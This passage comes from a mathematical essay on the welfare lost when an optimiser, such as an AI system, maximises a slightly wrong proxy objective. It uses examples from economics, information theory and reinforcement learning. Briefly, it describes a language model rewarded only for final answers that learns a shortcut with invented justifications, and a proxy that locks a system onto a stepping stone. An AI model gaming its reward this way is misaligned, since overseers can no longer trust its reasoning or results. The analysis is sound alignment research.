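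Unlike an error in an objective, the oil shortage changed the amount of oil directly, so strong curvature made the loss large. When an error tilts an objective, weak curvature makes the loss large instead. In both cases, a second-order term need not be small, even when the shock is moderate.

Another calculation in the same paper is closer to the case of a proxy, because the first-order effects cancel. Baqaee and Farhi simulated an economy in which each industry's productivity goes up and down at random. Good and bad shocks offset each other to first order, leaving an average loss with two parts, both second order in the same shocks. The first part arises because people dislike uneven consumption. Robert Lucas argued in 1987 that this cost of business cycles is tiny, and in the simulation it is about 0.01% for yearly shocks and 0.05% for shocks over four years. The second part arises from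 complementarity in production. If workers can't change industries, it is more than twenty times as large, at 0.23% and 1.3%.

### A constant that nobody could pin down

In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, a group of economists had to estimate such a constant in a hurry. The question was what would happen to Germany if it lost its energy imports from Russia. In the simplest version of their model, which Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2024) set out in *What if?*, energy makes up a share α of the economy, and the change in output is

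Δlog Y ≈ α Δlog E + ½(1 − 1/σ)α(1 − α)(Δlog E)².

Here Y is output, E is the supply of energy, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily businesses and households can replace energy with other things. At σ = 0 they can't replace it at all. With α = 0.04, a 10% cut in energy reduces output by 0.4% to first order, whatever σ is. The second-order term depends on σ as follows.

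| Elasticity σ | Constant in front of (Δlog E)² | Further output lost after a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | −0.17 | 0.17% |
| 0.04 | −0.46 | 0.46% |
| 0.01 | −1.90 | 1.90% |

As σ approaches zero, the constant grows without limit, and the approximation eventually breaks down, since a 10% cut in energy can't reduce output by more than 10% in this model. In a 2022 note from the French research centre CEPREMAP, raising σ from 0 to 0.1 reduced the estimated fall in GDP from 30% to 1.57%.

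Most published estimates of σ for gas and energy over periods of less than a year lie between about 0.15 and 0.25. But these estimates come mainly from ordinary price changes, and Bachmann and colleagues warn that the elasticity is very hard to measure for a change as large as the one they studied. They therefore used values well below the published range, added a margin for effects outside the model, and predicted a loss of 0.5% to 3% of GDP. Geerolf (2023), in *The "Baqaee-Farhi Approach" and a Russian Gas Embargo*, objected that their approach was strongly biased towards finding small effects.

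Russia stopped most of its pipeline gas in late summer 2022. Over the four quarters from that July, forecasts made in the spring were 1.9% higher than actual GDP, and the gap had grown to 3% after one year. That is within the predicted range and far from the ruin that several politicians and business leaders had expected. This isn't a clean test, because other things also changed that year and gas consumption fell by about 20%, not the 30% the economists had allowed for. Still, the economists had a model with the constant written out, as control theorists do for some of their problems, and decades of data on its main ingredient. For an AI's objective, the corresponding ingredients are the slope of the error and the curvature of what people truly value, at an optimum that nobody has located.

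## How large can the error be before the quadratic formula fails?

The quadratic formula uses the slope of the error and the curvature of the true objective at a single point, x*. A larger error moves the optimiser further from x*, where both may be quite different. One version of the planner's problem can be solved exactly for errors of every size, so we can use it to see how far off the formula can be.

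### A planner with the wrong weights

Suppose the planner divides a budget of 1 among n services, and the true objective is

U = a₁ ln x₁ + a₂ ln x₂ + ... + aₙ ln xₙ,

where the weights aᵢ add up to 1. A little more money for service i is worth aᵢ/xᵢ per unit. At the best division this value is the same for every service, so each service's share equals its weight, xᵢ = aᵢ. Now let the planner use the right kind of objective with the wrong weights, bᵢ, which also add up to 1. By the same reasoning she chooses the shares bᵢ, and the welfare loss is

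loss = Σ aᵢ ln(aᵢ/bᵢ).

This expression is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, from information theory. It is the average extra length of a message when an engineer designs a code for symbol frequencies b but the real frequencies are a (Sason, 2026, *Relative Entropy under Ordered Chi-Squared Constraints*). Similarly, if a gambler splits her capital among the horses in each race according to probabilities b, but the true probabilities are a, her capital's long-run logarithmic growth rate falls by the same amount. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023) uses this result to study how cells cope with changing conditions.

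For the quadratic formula we need only the curvature of aᵢ ln xᵢ at xᵢ = aᵢ, which is 1/aᵢ. Moving from a to b therefore costs about

½ Σ (bᵢ − aᵢ)²/aᵢ.

Suppose two services are equally important, but the planner gives them weights of 0.5 + t and 0.5 − t. The exact loss is −½ ln(1 − 4t²), and the quadratic formula gives 2t². Cutting every share by a fraction c lowers U by −ln(1 − c), so we can express each loss as an equivalent cut in the whole budget.

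| t | Planner's shares | Exact loss | Quadratic formula | Exact loss as a budget cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55% and 45% | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.5% |
| 0.25 | 75% and 25% | 0.144 | 0.125 | 13% |
| 0.45 | 95% and 5% | 0.830 | 0.405 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 100% and 0% | infinite | 0.5 | 100% |

The formula is within 10% of the true loss until t is about 0.21, where one service gets 71% of the budget, so it works well even for errors that aren't tiny. At t = 0.45 it gives less than half of the true loss. At t = 0.5 one service gets nothing, but the formula still gives a loss of only 0.5, equivalent to a 39% budget cut.

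The planner had the same U in the first example, where the error was h = x, but the formula overstated the loss there because the error had a different shape. In that example, the proxy adds a fixed bonus for health spending. The planner still values schools as much as she should, and her concern for them grows as their budget shrinks. Wrong weights weaken that concern. They give h = ln x − ln(1 − x), whose slope rises from 4 at an even split to 21 when one service gets 95% of the budget, while the formula uses 4 throughout.

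The quadratic formula does not fail for every logarithmic objective. *Objective and subjective entropy measures of portfolio suboptimality* (Sharma, 2026) analyses an investor who maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth and can trade at every instant. Her loss is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but it is exactly quadratic in the distance between her position and the best one, however large the mistake. Prices in that model never jump, so she can always adjust a bad position before she loses everything, whereas the planner commits the whole budget at once.

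Information theorists have long used the quadratic expression as a shortcut. *Regularized Estimation of Information via High Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2020) warns that it is a local approximation "but not an upper bound". Sason proves a bound that does hold for every pair of weightings:

loss ≤ ⅓ Σ (bᵢ − aᵢ)²/bᵢ + ⅙ Σ (bᵢ − aᵢ)²/aᵢ.

The first sum has the planner's weights in the denominator, so it becomes infinite when she leaves out something that matters, as it should. For the two equal services, the bound at t = 0.25 is 0.153, close to the exact loss of 0.144. At t = 0.45 the bound is 1.56, nearly twice the exact loss.

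### Almost leaving something out

Nearly forgetting one small service is a more worrying case than splitting the budget unevenly between two big ones. Suppose a service deserves 1% of the budget and the planner gives it 0.01%, spreading the rest over the other services in the right proportions. The exact loss is 0.036, while the formula gives 0.005, about a seventh of that.

The formula can also overstate the loss just as badly. If the service deserves 0.01% and she gives it 1%, the formula gives a loss of 0.49, but the exact loss is 0.0095, which is close to the share of the budget she wasted. Sason shows that with three or more services, the exact loss can be arbitrarily close to zero while the formula's value stays fixed.

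Giving the neglected service one hundredth of its proper share causes a true loss equivalent to a budget cut of only 3.6%, although this is seven times the loss the formula gives. Under logarithmic utility, each further tenfold reduction in the service's share adds only about 0.023 to the loss, and the loss is unlimited only if a service is omitted completely. Sason gives an extreme case in which a good of weight t receives a share of te^(−1/t). As t shrinks, the quadratic formula tends to zero while the true loss tends to 1. But with t = 0.01, a loss that large requires a share of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶, which is too small to occur in any real budget.

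The loss from neglecting a service depends on the objective. √x stays finite when a service gets nothing, while −1/x falls much faster than ln x as x approaches zero. The table gives the equivalent budget cuts when each of these functions replaces ln x. In each case, the small service should get 1% of the budget under the true weights, but the planner undervalues it relative to everything else.

| Planner's error | √x | ln x | −1/x |
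|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 10% too low | 0.010% | 0.005% | 0.003% |
| Weight 100 times too low | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| Weight 10,000 times too low | 1% | 8% | 49% |
| Weight of zero | 1% | 100% | 100% |

With √x, forgetting the service does as much harm as losing 1% of the budget, which is the share the service should have had. With −1/x, giving the service some weight, but far too little, can do as much harm as losing half the budget.

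The first and second rows rank the three objectives in opposite orders. A 10% error does the most damage under √x, because a flatter objective lets the error move more money. Under −1/x the planner keeps the shares close to correct until the error is very large, but by then the neglected service is severely underfunded. Someone who used the quadratic formula to choose the safest objective would therefore pick −1/x, which is the worst of the three for large errors.

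The formula can't distinguish these cases because they differ only by a constant multiplier near the best division. All three losses are f-divergences when measured against the shares the planner chooses. George, Zheng and Bansal (2024) point out in *Divergence Inequalities with Applications in Ergodic Theory* that every well-behaved f-divergence is approximately the same sum of squares when the two sets of shares are close. *Economics of disagreement* (2018) extends the betting version to investors who are more or less cautious than the logarithm implies, and the formula then includes the Rényi divergence, a generalisation of the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

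### A threshold for small errors

The planner's problem is unusual in having an exact solution. For most objectives, one can at best find a threshold, an error size below which the quadratic bound is certain to hold. Calculus textbooks usually justify the step from a small error to a small move with the implicit function theorem. The theorem guarantees that a solution exists in some neighbourhood of the original one, but *Estimates on the size of the domain of the Implicit Function Theorem* (Jindal, Chatterjee and Banavar, 2022) stresses that it does not give the neighbourhood's size. One of the paper's applications is calculating how much the power flows in an electrical network can vary before its stable operating point is no longer assured.

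Deriving a threshold for the optimiser's problem takes three steps. Let μ be the smallest curvature of U at x* in any direction. Let M be the fastest rate at which the curvature can change as x moves away from x*, and let G be an upper bound on the slope of h.

1. The curvature starts at μ or more and falls by at most M per unit of distance. Within a distance r = μ/(2M) of x*, it is therefore at least μ/2.

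2. At the edge of this neighbourhood, U slopes back towards x* with a steepness of at least (μ/2) × r = μ²/(4M). The error can push the other way with a steepness of at most εG. If εG is less than μ²/(4M), the proxy is falling as one crosses the edge outwards, so its highest point in the neighbourhood lies inside.

3. At that point the slopes of U and εh cancel, so U has a slope of at most εG there. Since the slope has been building up from zero at a rate of at least μ/2, the height lost on the way is at most (εG)²/(2 × μ/2).

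The result is

loss ≤ ε²G²/μ whenever εG < μ²/(4M).

The loss is guaranteed to be at most ε²G²/μ for ε up to μ²/(4MG), at least when the optimiser stays in the neighbourhood. This bound is twice the largest loss that the quadratic formula gives for an error of this steepness. An O(ε²) claim alone specifies neither the constant G²/μ nor the range of ε over which the bound holds.

The function U = −½x² + x³/6 shows how cautious this threshold is. Near its peak at x* = 0, μ and M are both 1, so with the tilt h = x the guarantee covers errors up to 0.25. At ε = 0.2 the loss is 0.0235, compared with 0.02 from the formula and 0.04 from the bound. At ε = 0.49 the loss is 0.263, more than twice the formula's 0.120. Once ε passes 0.5, the proxy has no peak near x* where the optimiser could stop, because U never falls faster than 0.5 per unit of x for x > 0 and so the proxy keeps rising.

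The simple threshold is therefore within a factor of two of the best possible one. For a straight tilt like this, the theorem of Jindal and colleagues achieves the best possible threshold, guaranteeing a nearby solution whenever εG is below μ²/(2M). When h is curved, their limit also depends on how sharply h bends, because their theorem guarantees that the nearby solution is unique. The three steps above show only that the best point in the neighbourhood is a good one.

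The calculation differs slightly for the two equally important services, where the curvature of U never falls below 4 but h gets steeper away from the even split. If we confine the argument to a range of 0.29 either side of that split, the slope of h is at most 6, and the loss is guaranteed to be at most 4.5t² for every t below 0.19. The inequality actually holds until t is about 0.46, so an error beyond a proven threshold may still do little harm.

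Researchers in other fields use much the same argument. *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2018) approximates how a fitted statistical model changes when its data points get new weights. Its proof shows first that the new parameters stay close to the old ones, then that the curvature there is nearly unchanged, and finally that the approximation is accurate. *Explicit Second-Order Bounds on the Domain of Validity for Lyapunov-Schmidt Reduction* (2026) applies the radii of Jindal and colleagues to a method for simplifying systems of equations.

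The safe distance can also depend on the number of parameters, d. *Finite-sample analysis of M-estimators using self-concordance* (2018) first justifies the second-order approximation only within a radius that shrinks like 1/√d, then uses a more careful argument to get a radius that does not shrink with d. A small threshold may therefore be due to a loose proof or to the problem itself.

### Jumps between peaks

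So far the threshold guarantees only that the proxy has a good peak near x*. A person or program that starts at x* and improves its choice in small steps would find that peak. A true maximiser chooses the option with the highest proxy score overall, which may be far from x*.

Ruling this out requires a limit on the height of the error as well as its slope. Let B be the largest absolute value of h over all available options, and suppose that every option outside the neighbourhood is truly worse than x* by at least Δ. The proxy can underrate x* by at most εB and overrate a distant option by at most εB. If

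2εB < Δ,

no distant option can overtake x*, and the optimiser stays in the neighbourhood. *Reciprocal Convex Costs for Ratio Matching* (2026) proves the same condition for a finite list of options, and calls the gap Δ the decision margin.

Suppose U has a peak of height 1 and another, some distance away, of height 0.98. Let B, G and μ all equal 1. The condition then holds while ε is below 0.01. If the proxy underrates the first peak and overrates the second by the maximum amount, their scores are about 1 − ε and 0.98 + ε. Just above ε = 0.01, the optimiser switches to the second peak, and the loss is 0.02. The quadratic formula gives at most 0.00005, which is 400 times too small.

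The third loss in the earlier table of O(ε²) losses came from such a jump. The formula is accurate at ε = 0.009, so a planner who checked it there would not have detected the jump.

The loss of 0.02 in this example is small because an error of 0.01 can't make a much worse option look best. The size of a jump is at most 2εB, which is proportional to the error rather than its square. This limit holds for errors of any size. For ε = 0.01, the quadratic formula would give a loss below 0.0001, not 0.02.

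More options can greatly shrink the region of validity. If a hundred rival peaks are evenly spaced in height between 0.98 and just below 1, the smallest gap is 0.0002, and the condition guarantees the quadratic formula only for ε below 0.0001. The first jumps would lose very little welfare, since the highest rivals are almost as good as x*. But as ε grows, the optimiser can move to worse and worse peaks, so the loss may rise roughly in proportion to ε almost from the start.

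The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where developers train a system by rewarding its actions. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies how the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, depends on the reward. The value of the best policy changes smoothly with the reward. If no single reward changes by more than η, no action's long-run value changes by more than η/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each step's reward relative to the step before. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.0001 per step can add up to 0.01, enough to reach the switching point in the example with two peaks.

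The best policy itself need not change smoothly. Xu proves that when two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make the system switch from one to the other. This sounds alarming, but if the tie is in the true objective, switching costs nothing, because both actions are equally good. The harm arises when the actions tie only in the reward. Xu's example is a language model that developers reward for correct final answers alone. Sound reasoning and a shortcut with an invented justification then score the same, and some trivial difference may settle which one the model learns. (The cause here is an omitted attribute, the quality of the reasoning, which is a large error in the objective even though the final nudge is small.)

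Developers can also exploit ties, for instance by adding a small penalty for long-windedness to tip a model towards concise answers. Xu shows that entropy regularisation, a common technique that rewards randomness in the model's choices, removes the sudden switches. However, it also makes the model sometimes take actions it rates as worse.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes a jump with more serious consequences. In its example, a system can reach its real goal only rarely, however well it acts, but it can stay at a stepping stone towards the goal indefinitely. If the proxy gives even a small reward for being at the stepping stone, the best policy under the proxy is to stay there. The quadratic formula fails here because it assumes a smooth peak. The system's possible average behaviours form a flat triangle, so a slight turn in the direction of the objective moves the best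 point from the aligned corner to another one.

Ruling out a jump in advance is hard. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024), a paper on machine learning with uncertain data, avoids assuming that the best option moves continuously with the objective, calling this "a strong condition and difficult to verify in practice". Using the margin Δ instead requires knowing something about the true value of every distant option, including those nobody has thought of.

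The limit B must also hold for every option. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) constructs proxies that match human values except in a tiny region around the worst possible outcome, where they assign high value. The average gap between such a proxy and the true objective can be arbitrarily small, but a strong enough optimiser will still choose an outcome in the region where the gap is large. According to the paper, most natural proxies are probably much better than these.

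## Does the loss grow with the number of things that matter?

The quadratic formula adds a term for every direction in which the optimiser's choice can move, but whether a longer list of things that matter means a larger loss depends on what stays fixed as the list grows.

Suppose n separate attributes matter, and the best level of each is zero:

U = −½(x₁² + x₂² + ... + xₙ²).

The curvature is 1 in every direction. Let the proxy overvalue each attribute slightly, with h = x₁ + x₂ + ... + xₙ and ε = 0.01. Each attribute ends up 0.01 too high, which adds 0.00005 to the welfare loss. The total loss is therefore nε²/2, which reaches 0.5 with ten thousand attributes.

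Now let U be the average over the attributes instead of the total. If the errors also shrink to 1/n of their old size, the optimiser makes the same choice as before and the loss is 0.00005 for every n. But if the errors keep their old size, each attribute moves n times as far, because the curvature is only 1/n, and the loss is n²ε²/2.

| Attributes | U is a total | U is an average, and the errors shrink with it | U is an average, and the errors don't shrink |
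|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 5,000 |

The first two columns of losses show the same choices in different units. If each attribute adds equally to what is at stake, the total at stake is ten thousand times as large with ten thousand attributes as with one, and the fraction lost is the same. The last column is more worrying because the error about each attribute stays the same size while a fixed total is divided among more attributes.

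Both patterns occur in the planner's budget with logarithmic utility. Suppose n services are equally important, so each deserves a weight of 1/n, and the planner makes half of the weights too high by a fraction δ and the other half too low by the same fraction. Her loss is

−½ ln(1 − δ²),

whatever n is. Weights that are 10% off cost the equivalent of 0.5% of the budget with ten million services, just as they did with two.

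If every weight is instead off by a fixed amount, say 0.001, then δ = 0.001n and the loss at first grows as n². The loss is 0.00005 with 10 services, 0.005 with 100 and 0.144 with 500. With 1,000 services it is infinite, because half of the services get nothing. Rounding causes errors of this kind. A planner who rounds weights to the nearest hundredth makes no error with ten equal services, but with 1,000 equal services she rounds every weight to zero.

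### The largest error and the length of the error

Suppose someone checks the proxy and finds that no attribute's slope is wrong by more than 0.01. This is the largest single error. The quadratic formula depends instead on the squares of all the errors together, and when the curvature is the same in every direction, only on their Euclidean length:

length = √(g₁² + g₂² + ... + gₙ²).

The length of the error vector is between 1 and √n times the largest single error, and it reaches the upper limit when all n errors are equally big. Since the loss depends on the square of the length, the loss for a stated error size can be n times as large if that size is the largest single error instead of the length. For example, ten thousand errors of 0.01 have a length of 1. With a curvature of 1, "an error of 0.01" therefore means a loss of 0.00005 if 0.01 is the length, but possibly 0.5 if it is the largest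 single error.

The length of a misallocation is a natural measure of its size because length and the curvature of U together bound the welfare loss. According to a theorem in *Information Requirements for Service Allocation and Aggregate Verification* (2026), the loss from giving people the wrong mix of services is between μ/2 and L/2 times the squared length of the misallocation, where μ and L are the least and greatest curvature of U.

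The conversion also affects guaranteed bounds. The bound ε²G²/μ holds while εG is below μ²/(4M), where G is an upper limit on the length of the slope of h. If we know only that no single component of that slope exceeds g, G may be as large as g√n. With n = 10,000, the bound becomes 10,000 times larger than it would be for a single attribute, and the range of ε in which it holds becomes 100 times shorter.

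The shorter range can be an artefact of the proof. When the attributes don't interact in either U or h, the three-step argument applies to each of them separately, so the range does not shrink. The total loss is still the sum of the n separate losses.

### Do independent errors cancel?

The loss adds up the squares of the errors, so even many small random errors don't average out. A planner who overfunds one service and underfunds another loses welfare on both.

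Suppose the slope errors in the n perpendicular directions are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation s. The expected loss is

½s²(1/μ₁ + 1/μ₂ + ... + 1/μₙ).

If every direction has the same curvature μ, this is ns²/(2μ), which is no better than if all the errors had size s and the same sign. Independence helps when the curvatures differ, because it makes the whole error unlikely to lie along the flattest direction.

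If 99 of 100 directions have a curvature of 1, the last has a curvature of 0.01, and s = 0.01, then the expected loss is about 0.01. Half of it comes from the flat direction. The error's typical length is 0.1. As in the hospital example, an error of that length entirely along the flat direction would cause a loss of 0.5, which is fifty times the expected loss.

Dividing the sum in brackets by its largest term gives the effective rank of the inverse Hessian, which is about 2 in this example although n is 100. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) uses the same quantity in the related problem of learning a utility function from people's choices between pairs of options. Apart from some baseline requirements, the amount of data needed there depends on the curvature of the fitting problem only through the effective rank. *Semiparametric plug-in estimation, sup-norm risk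 bounds, marginal optimization, and inference* (2025) likewise requires enough observations per effective parameter, not per parameter. A low effective rank does not by itself mean that the loss is small. It is low in this example because one direction is so flat that it accounts for half of the loss.

The source of the errors matters too. Kan and Zhou (2005), in *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied a mean-variance investor who forecasts each asset's return by its average over the past T months. If returns are normally distributed and she knows their covariance matrix, her expected loss from choosing among N risky assets is

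N/(2γT),

where γ measures her aversion to risk and is twice the λ of the earlier portfolio example. The correlations between the assets have dropped out. Swapping one stock for a near-copy is still a flat direction, but the difference between their returns hardly varies, so its past average is an accurate forecast. Her errors are smallest where her objective is flattest, and each direction contributes the same amount to the loss. A systematic error, such as a fixed overestimate of one stock's return, need not be small there.

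The loss can still be large because it grows with N. In one of Kan and Zhou's examples, there are 10 risky assets, γ is 3, and the best portfolio has a monthly Sharpe ratio (expected return above the riskless rate, divided by volatility) of 0.2. That portfolio is worth as much to the investor as a guaranteed 0.67% a month. With five years of data, the expected loss is 2.78% a month, so she would be better off holding no risky assets. She needs 250 months of data to break even, or 296 if she also has to estimate the covariance matrix.

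Additional assets also bring new opportunities. In a second example there are 25 assets and the Sharpe ratio is 0.3, which raises the value of the best portfolio to 1.5% a month. If the investor knows the covariance matrix, she does better with the larger set only when she has more than 300 months of data. In *Optimal Portfolio Size*, Lassance, Vanderveken and Vrins (2025) use this trade-off to choose the number of assets before choosing how much of each to hold. In their tests, these portfolios outperformed the same strategies applied to every available asset.

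### Learning an objective from many features

So far the proxy has been fixed, but a system that has to learn its objective from examples can make a small error larger. Suppose that each option has d measurable features, and that some linear function of these features is within ε of the true reward for every option. If the system were given that function and maximised it, it would lose at most 2ε. But it has to estimate the function by trying options, and the small departures from linearity can distort its estimate.

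*Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (Dong and Yang, 2023) summarises two earlier results on this problem. In the worst case, the number of trials needed to find an option whose loss is of order ε grows exponentially with d. With a number of trials that grows only polynomially, a system can find an option whose loss is of order ε√d, which is 1 for ε = 0.01 and d = 10,000. Dong and Yang prove that the problem is easier when only s of the features matter. For fixed s, a polynomial number of trials is then enough for a loss of order ε, although the number still grows exponentially with s.

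Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, attribute the difficulty to the need for predictions that are accurate for every option, not just on average. They study kernel methods, which predict the reward of a new option from its similarity to options already tried. For some one-dimensional problems, they reduce the amplification of ε from a square root of the effective dimension to a logarithm. For certain problems with m inputs, the amplification is a logarithm raised to the power 2m − 1. This grows much more slowly than a square root as the model becomes more detailed, but the exponent increases with the number of inputs.

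### Dimension inside a rate

How fast a loss shrinks with more data can also depend on dimension. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) considers decisions such as how much of each product a shop should stock before it knows the demand. The shop fits a probability distribution from a family with q parameters to n past observations, then makes the decision that would be best if the fitted distribution were correct. The true distribution may not belong to the family.

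The shop can fit the parameters in two ways. It can choose those that would have led to the cheapest decisions on the past data. The loss then has a fixed part, caused by the imperfect family, and a second-order part that shrinks like 1/n. Or it can choose the parameters that make the past data most probable. If the family is wrong, these can settle where the slope of the expected cost is not zero, as with the planner whose ministry had the wrong objective. Random errors in the fit then change the loss by an amount of order 1/√n.

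Elmachtoub and colleagues also calculate how well the second-order description fits at a finite n. They compare the probability that the suitably rescaled loss exceeds a given level with the probability that the quadratic limit predicts. Their bound on the difference includes a term of order

q^(9/4) n^(−1/2).

The number of fitted parameters is q, not the number of products or decisions, and the term limits the difference between two probabilities, not an amount of money. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative until the term falls below 1. If the hidden constant is 1, n must exceed q^(9/2), which is about 32,000 observations for 10 parameters and a billion for 100. With 100 parameters, the shop would need 400 billion observations to bring the term down to 0.05.

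Shao and Zhang (2021) proved this rate for a broad class of statistical estimates in *Berry-Esseen Bounds for Multivariate Nonlinear Statistics*. Their constant depends on the curvature of the fitting problem, among other things, so it may also grow if new parameters add flatter directions. The norm conversion also affects their bound. They let the length of the random slope errors grow like √d, where d is their symbol for the number of parameters, as it does when each component has a fixed size. One part of the bound contains the cube of that length, which gives a factor of d^(3/2).

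The shop may need far fewer than a billion observations. Shao and Zhang say "the order in d may not be optimal" in the general theorem behind their result. *Improved Berry-Esseen bounds for multivariate nonlinear statistics in convex distance* (Cai, Yang and Zhang, 2026) has since reduced the leading dimension factor in such a theorem from d^(1/2) to d^(1/4), so the exponent 9/4 is probably due in part to the method of proof.

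Some dependence on dimension is unavoidable in related problems. *Tight Bounds on the Laplace Approximation Accuracy in High Dimensions* (Katsevich, 2023) studies a common shortcut in Bayesian statistics that replaces the distribution of plausible parameter values with a bell curve fitted at its peak. It gives a case in which the error is at least of order d/√n, where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations. So in general, n must be much larger than d² for the error to be small. For 100 parameters, that means well over 10,000 observations.

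A cruder guarantee can be more useful to the shop. Elmachtoub and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss itself, beyond the part due to the imperfect family, for the method that fits parameters by the cost of past decisions. The bound's main term is a constant times √(q/n), which shrinks more slowly with n than the second-order rate. But with q = 100 parameters and n = 1,000,000 observations, √(q/n) is 0.01, while q^(9/4)n^(−1/2) is about 32. The constant includes the radius of the parameter space, which grows like √q if each parameter can vary over the same range.

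## What bounds can be proved for an error of a given size?

A guaranteed bound needs facts about U and h at every option the optimiser might choose, not only at x*. If the error is bounded, the loss is at most proportional to ε for any U. If the error has bounded slope and the downward curvature of U is everywhere at least some positive number μ, the loss is at most proportional to ε², with a known constant, for every ε.

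### When the error is never large

Suppose |h| is at most B at every available option. The optimiser picked x_ε, so the proxy must score it at least as high as x*:

U(x_ε) + εh(x_ε) ≥ U(x*) + εh(x*).

Moving terms across gives

loss ≤ ε(h(x_ε) − h(x*)) ≤ 2εB.

This is the limit that applied earlier to jumps between peaks.

The argument doesn't use slopes or curvature, so U can have many peaks or sudden drops, and the options can be a list of job applicants instead of points in a space. Flat directions, which can make a small tilt cause a large loss, don't affect the bound. The number of attributes that matter affects it only through B, which may be as large as n if each of n attributes can add 1 to the error.

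No bound smaller than 2β holds in general. *Dual-Frontier* (2026), a paper on agents that plan with a learned model of the world, gives an example with two actions. One is worth 2β and the other is worth nothing, but the agent's model values both at β. If the agent picks the worthless action, it loses 2β, even though each valuation was off by only β.

Limiting how far any score can be wrong does not give a second-order bound, even when U is a parabola. Let U = −½x², and suppose the proxy underrates x = 0 by 0.01, overrates x = 0.2 by 0.01, and scores nothing else higher than these two. Both options then have a proxy score of −0.01, and an optimiser that picks x = 0.2 loses 0.02. Halving the error would halve the largest possible loss, whereas a second-order bound would quarter it. *Quotient EM Under Misspecification* (Mallik, 2026) proves that if no score is wrong by more than δ, the choice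 can move at most √(4δ/μ), which is exactly 0.2 here.

### When the error is never steep

For a second-order guarantee, we need three more assumptions. First, the available options form a convex set, so every point on a straight line between two options is also available. Second, U is strongly concave, so its slope along any such line falls by at least μ per unit of distance. Third, the slope of h is at most G in any direction.

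Now walk in a straight line from x_ε to x*, a distance d. At the start of the walk the proxy can't be rising, or the optimiser would have done better by taking a small step the same way. So the slope of U in that direction is at most εG at the start, and after a distance s it is at most εG − μs. Adding up the slope over the whole walk gives the total rise in U, which is the loss:

loss ≤ εGd − ½μd².

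The right-hand side is largest when d = εG/μ. Whatever the distance turns out to be,

loss ≤ ε²G²/(2μ) for every ε.

In the planner's first problem, the curvature of U is never less than 4 and the slope of h = x is 1, so the loss is at most ε²/8. We derived the same bound earlier, but only by solving the problem exactly. The loss equals the bound when U is quadratic and h is linear, with its slope along the direction in which U curves least, so the constant can't be improved.

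A shorter proof works if x_ε is not on a boundary. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) derives a "gradient domination bound", which in this setting means that a point where U has slope g is at most g²/(2μ) below the peak. At an interior x_ε, the slopes of U and εh cancel, so g is at most εG and x_ε is at most ε²G²/(2μ) below the peak.

The walk argument also covers corners and edges, where U can have a slope at the optimum. Suppose the law requires the planner to give health at least 60% of the budget. The best legal share is then 60%, and moving more of the budget to health causes a first-order loss, at first about 0.42 per unit moved. The planner goes above 60% only when the proxy's bonus for health exceeds that rate. For ε below 0.42 she stays at 60% and loses nothing. At ε = 0.6 she gives health 64% and loses 0.020, less than half of the guaranteed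 limit of 0.045. Mallik proves a matching result about distance, that the choice moves by at most εG/μ on any closed convex set, corners included.

The proof requires only that no small step towards x* would raise the proxy score, so it still applies if the system gets stuck at a local maximum of the proxy that is lower than the global one. The bound 2εB does not apply in that case, because it relies on x_ε having a proxy score at least as high as that of x*.

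The bound applies only if μ and G hold over the whole set of options. When the planner uses the wrong weights for two equal services, the slope of the error grows without limit as either share approaches zero, so no finite G bounds it. If both shares must lie between 5% and 95%, G is about 21 and the loss is at most 55t², where t is the error in the weights. At t = 0.05 this bound is 0.14, about 28 times the true loss of 0.005.

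Most of that excess comes from not knowing which point the optimiser will choose. The walk uses the slope of h only at its starting point, x_ε. At the 55% share the planner chooses, that slope is 4.04, and replacing G with this value gives a limit of 0.0051. Measuring the error's slope at the chosen point therefore gives a much better guarantee than allowing for every point the optimiser might have chosen.

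### Which bound is tighter?

When all the assumptions hold, both bounds are valid, and the smaller one is the better guarantee. They are equal when 2εB = ε²G²/(2μ), so the quadratic bound is tighter only when

ε < 4μB/G².

Let U = −½x² and let the error be h = sin(10x). Then μ = 1, B = 1 and G = 10, so the bounds cross at ε = 0.04.

| ε | 2εB | ε²G²/(2μ) | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.0027 |
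| 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.0078 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.010 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 8 | 0.012 |

The actual loss levels off because the optimiser settles near the closest crest of the ripple, which is never far from zero. The bounds must also cover errors of the same height and steepness that are arranged to cause more loss. If the ripple had ten times as many waves, the crossing point would fall to 0.0004. The quadratic bound is therefore useful only over a very small range when errors are small but jagged.

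A flat direction has a similar effect. Suppose the planner who overvalues one of two hospitals may move at most one million either way. With μ = 0.01, G = 1 and B = 1, the two bounds are again equal at an error of 0.04. Her error is 0.1, which gives a quadratic bound of 0.5 and a height bound of 0.2, while the true loss is 0.005.

Giving the optimiser more options can only weaken these guarantees. Over a larger set, the error's maximum height and slope can only rise or stay the same, and the minimum curvature can only fall or stay the same. This matters for capable AI systems, which may have options that were unavailable when people checked the proxy.

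### A looser bound, and a loss of exactly zero

Yanç (2026), in *The Price of Relearning*, proves another second-order bound, for planning under uncertainty. An organisation, such as a retailer, makes a plan using a range of plausible forecasts. Later it collects data and rebuilds that range, which may change the recommended action. The standard based on the original range corresponds to U here, and the one based on the rebuilt range corresponds to V. Yanç measures the loss by the original standard.

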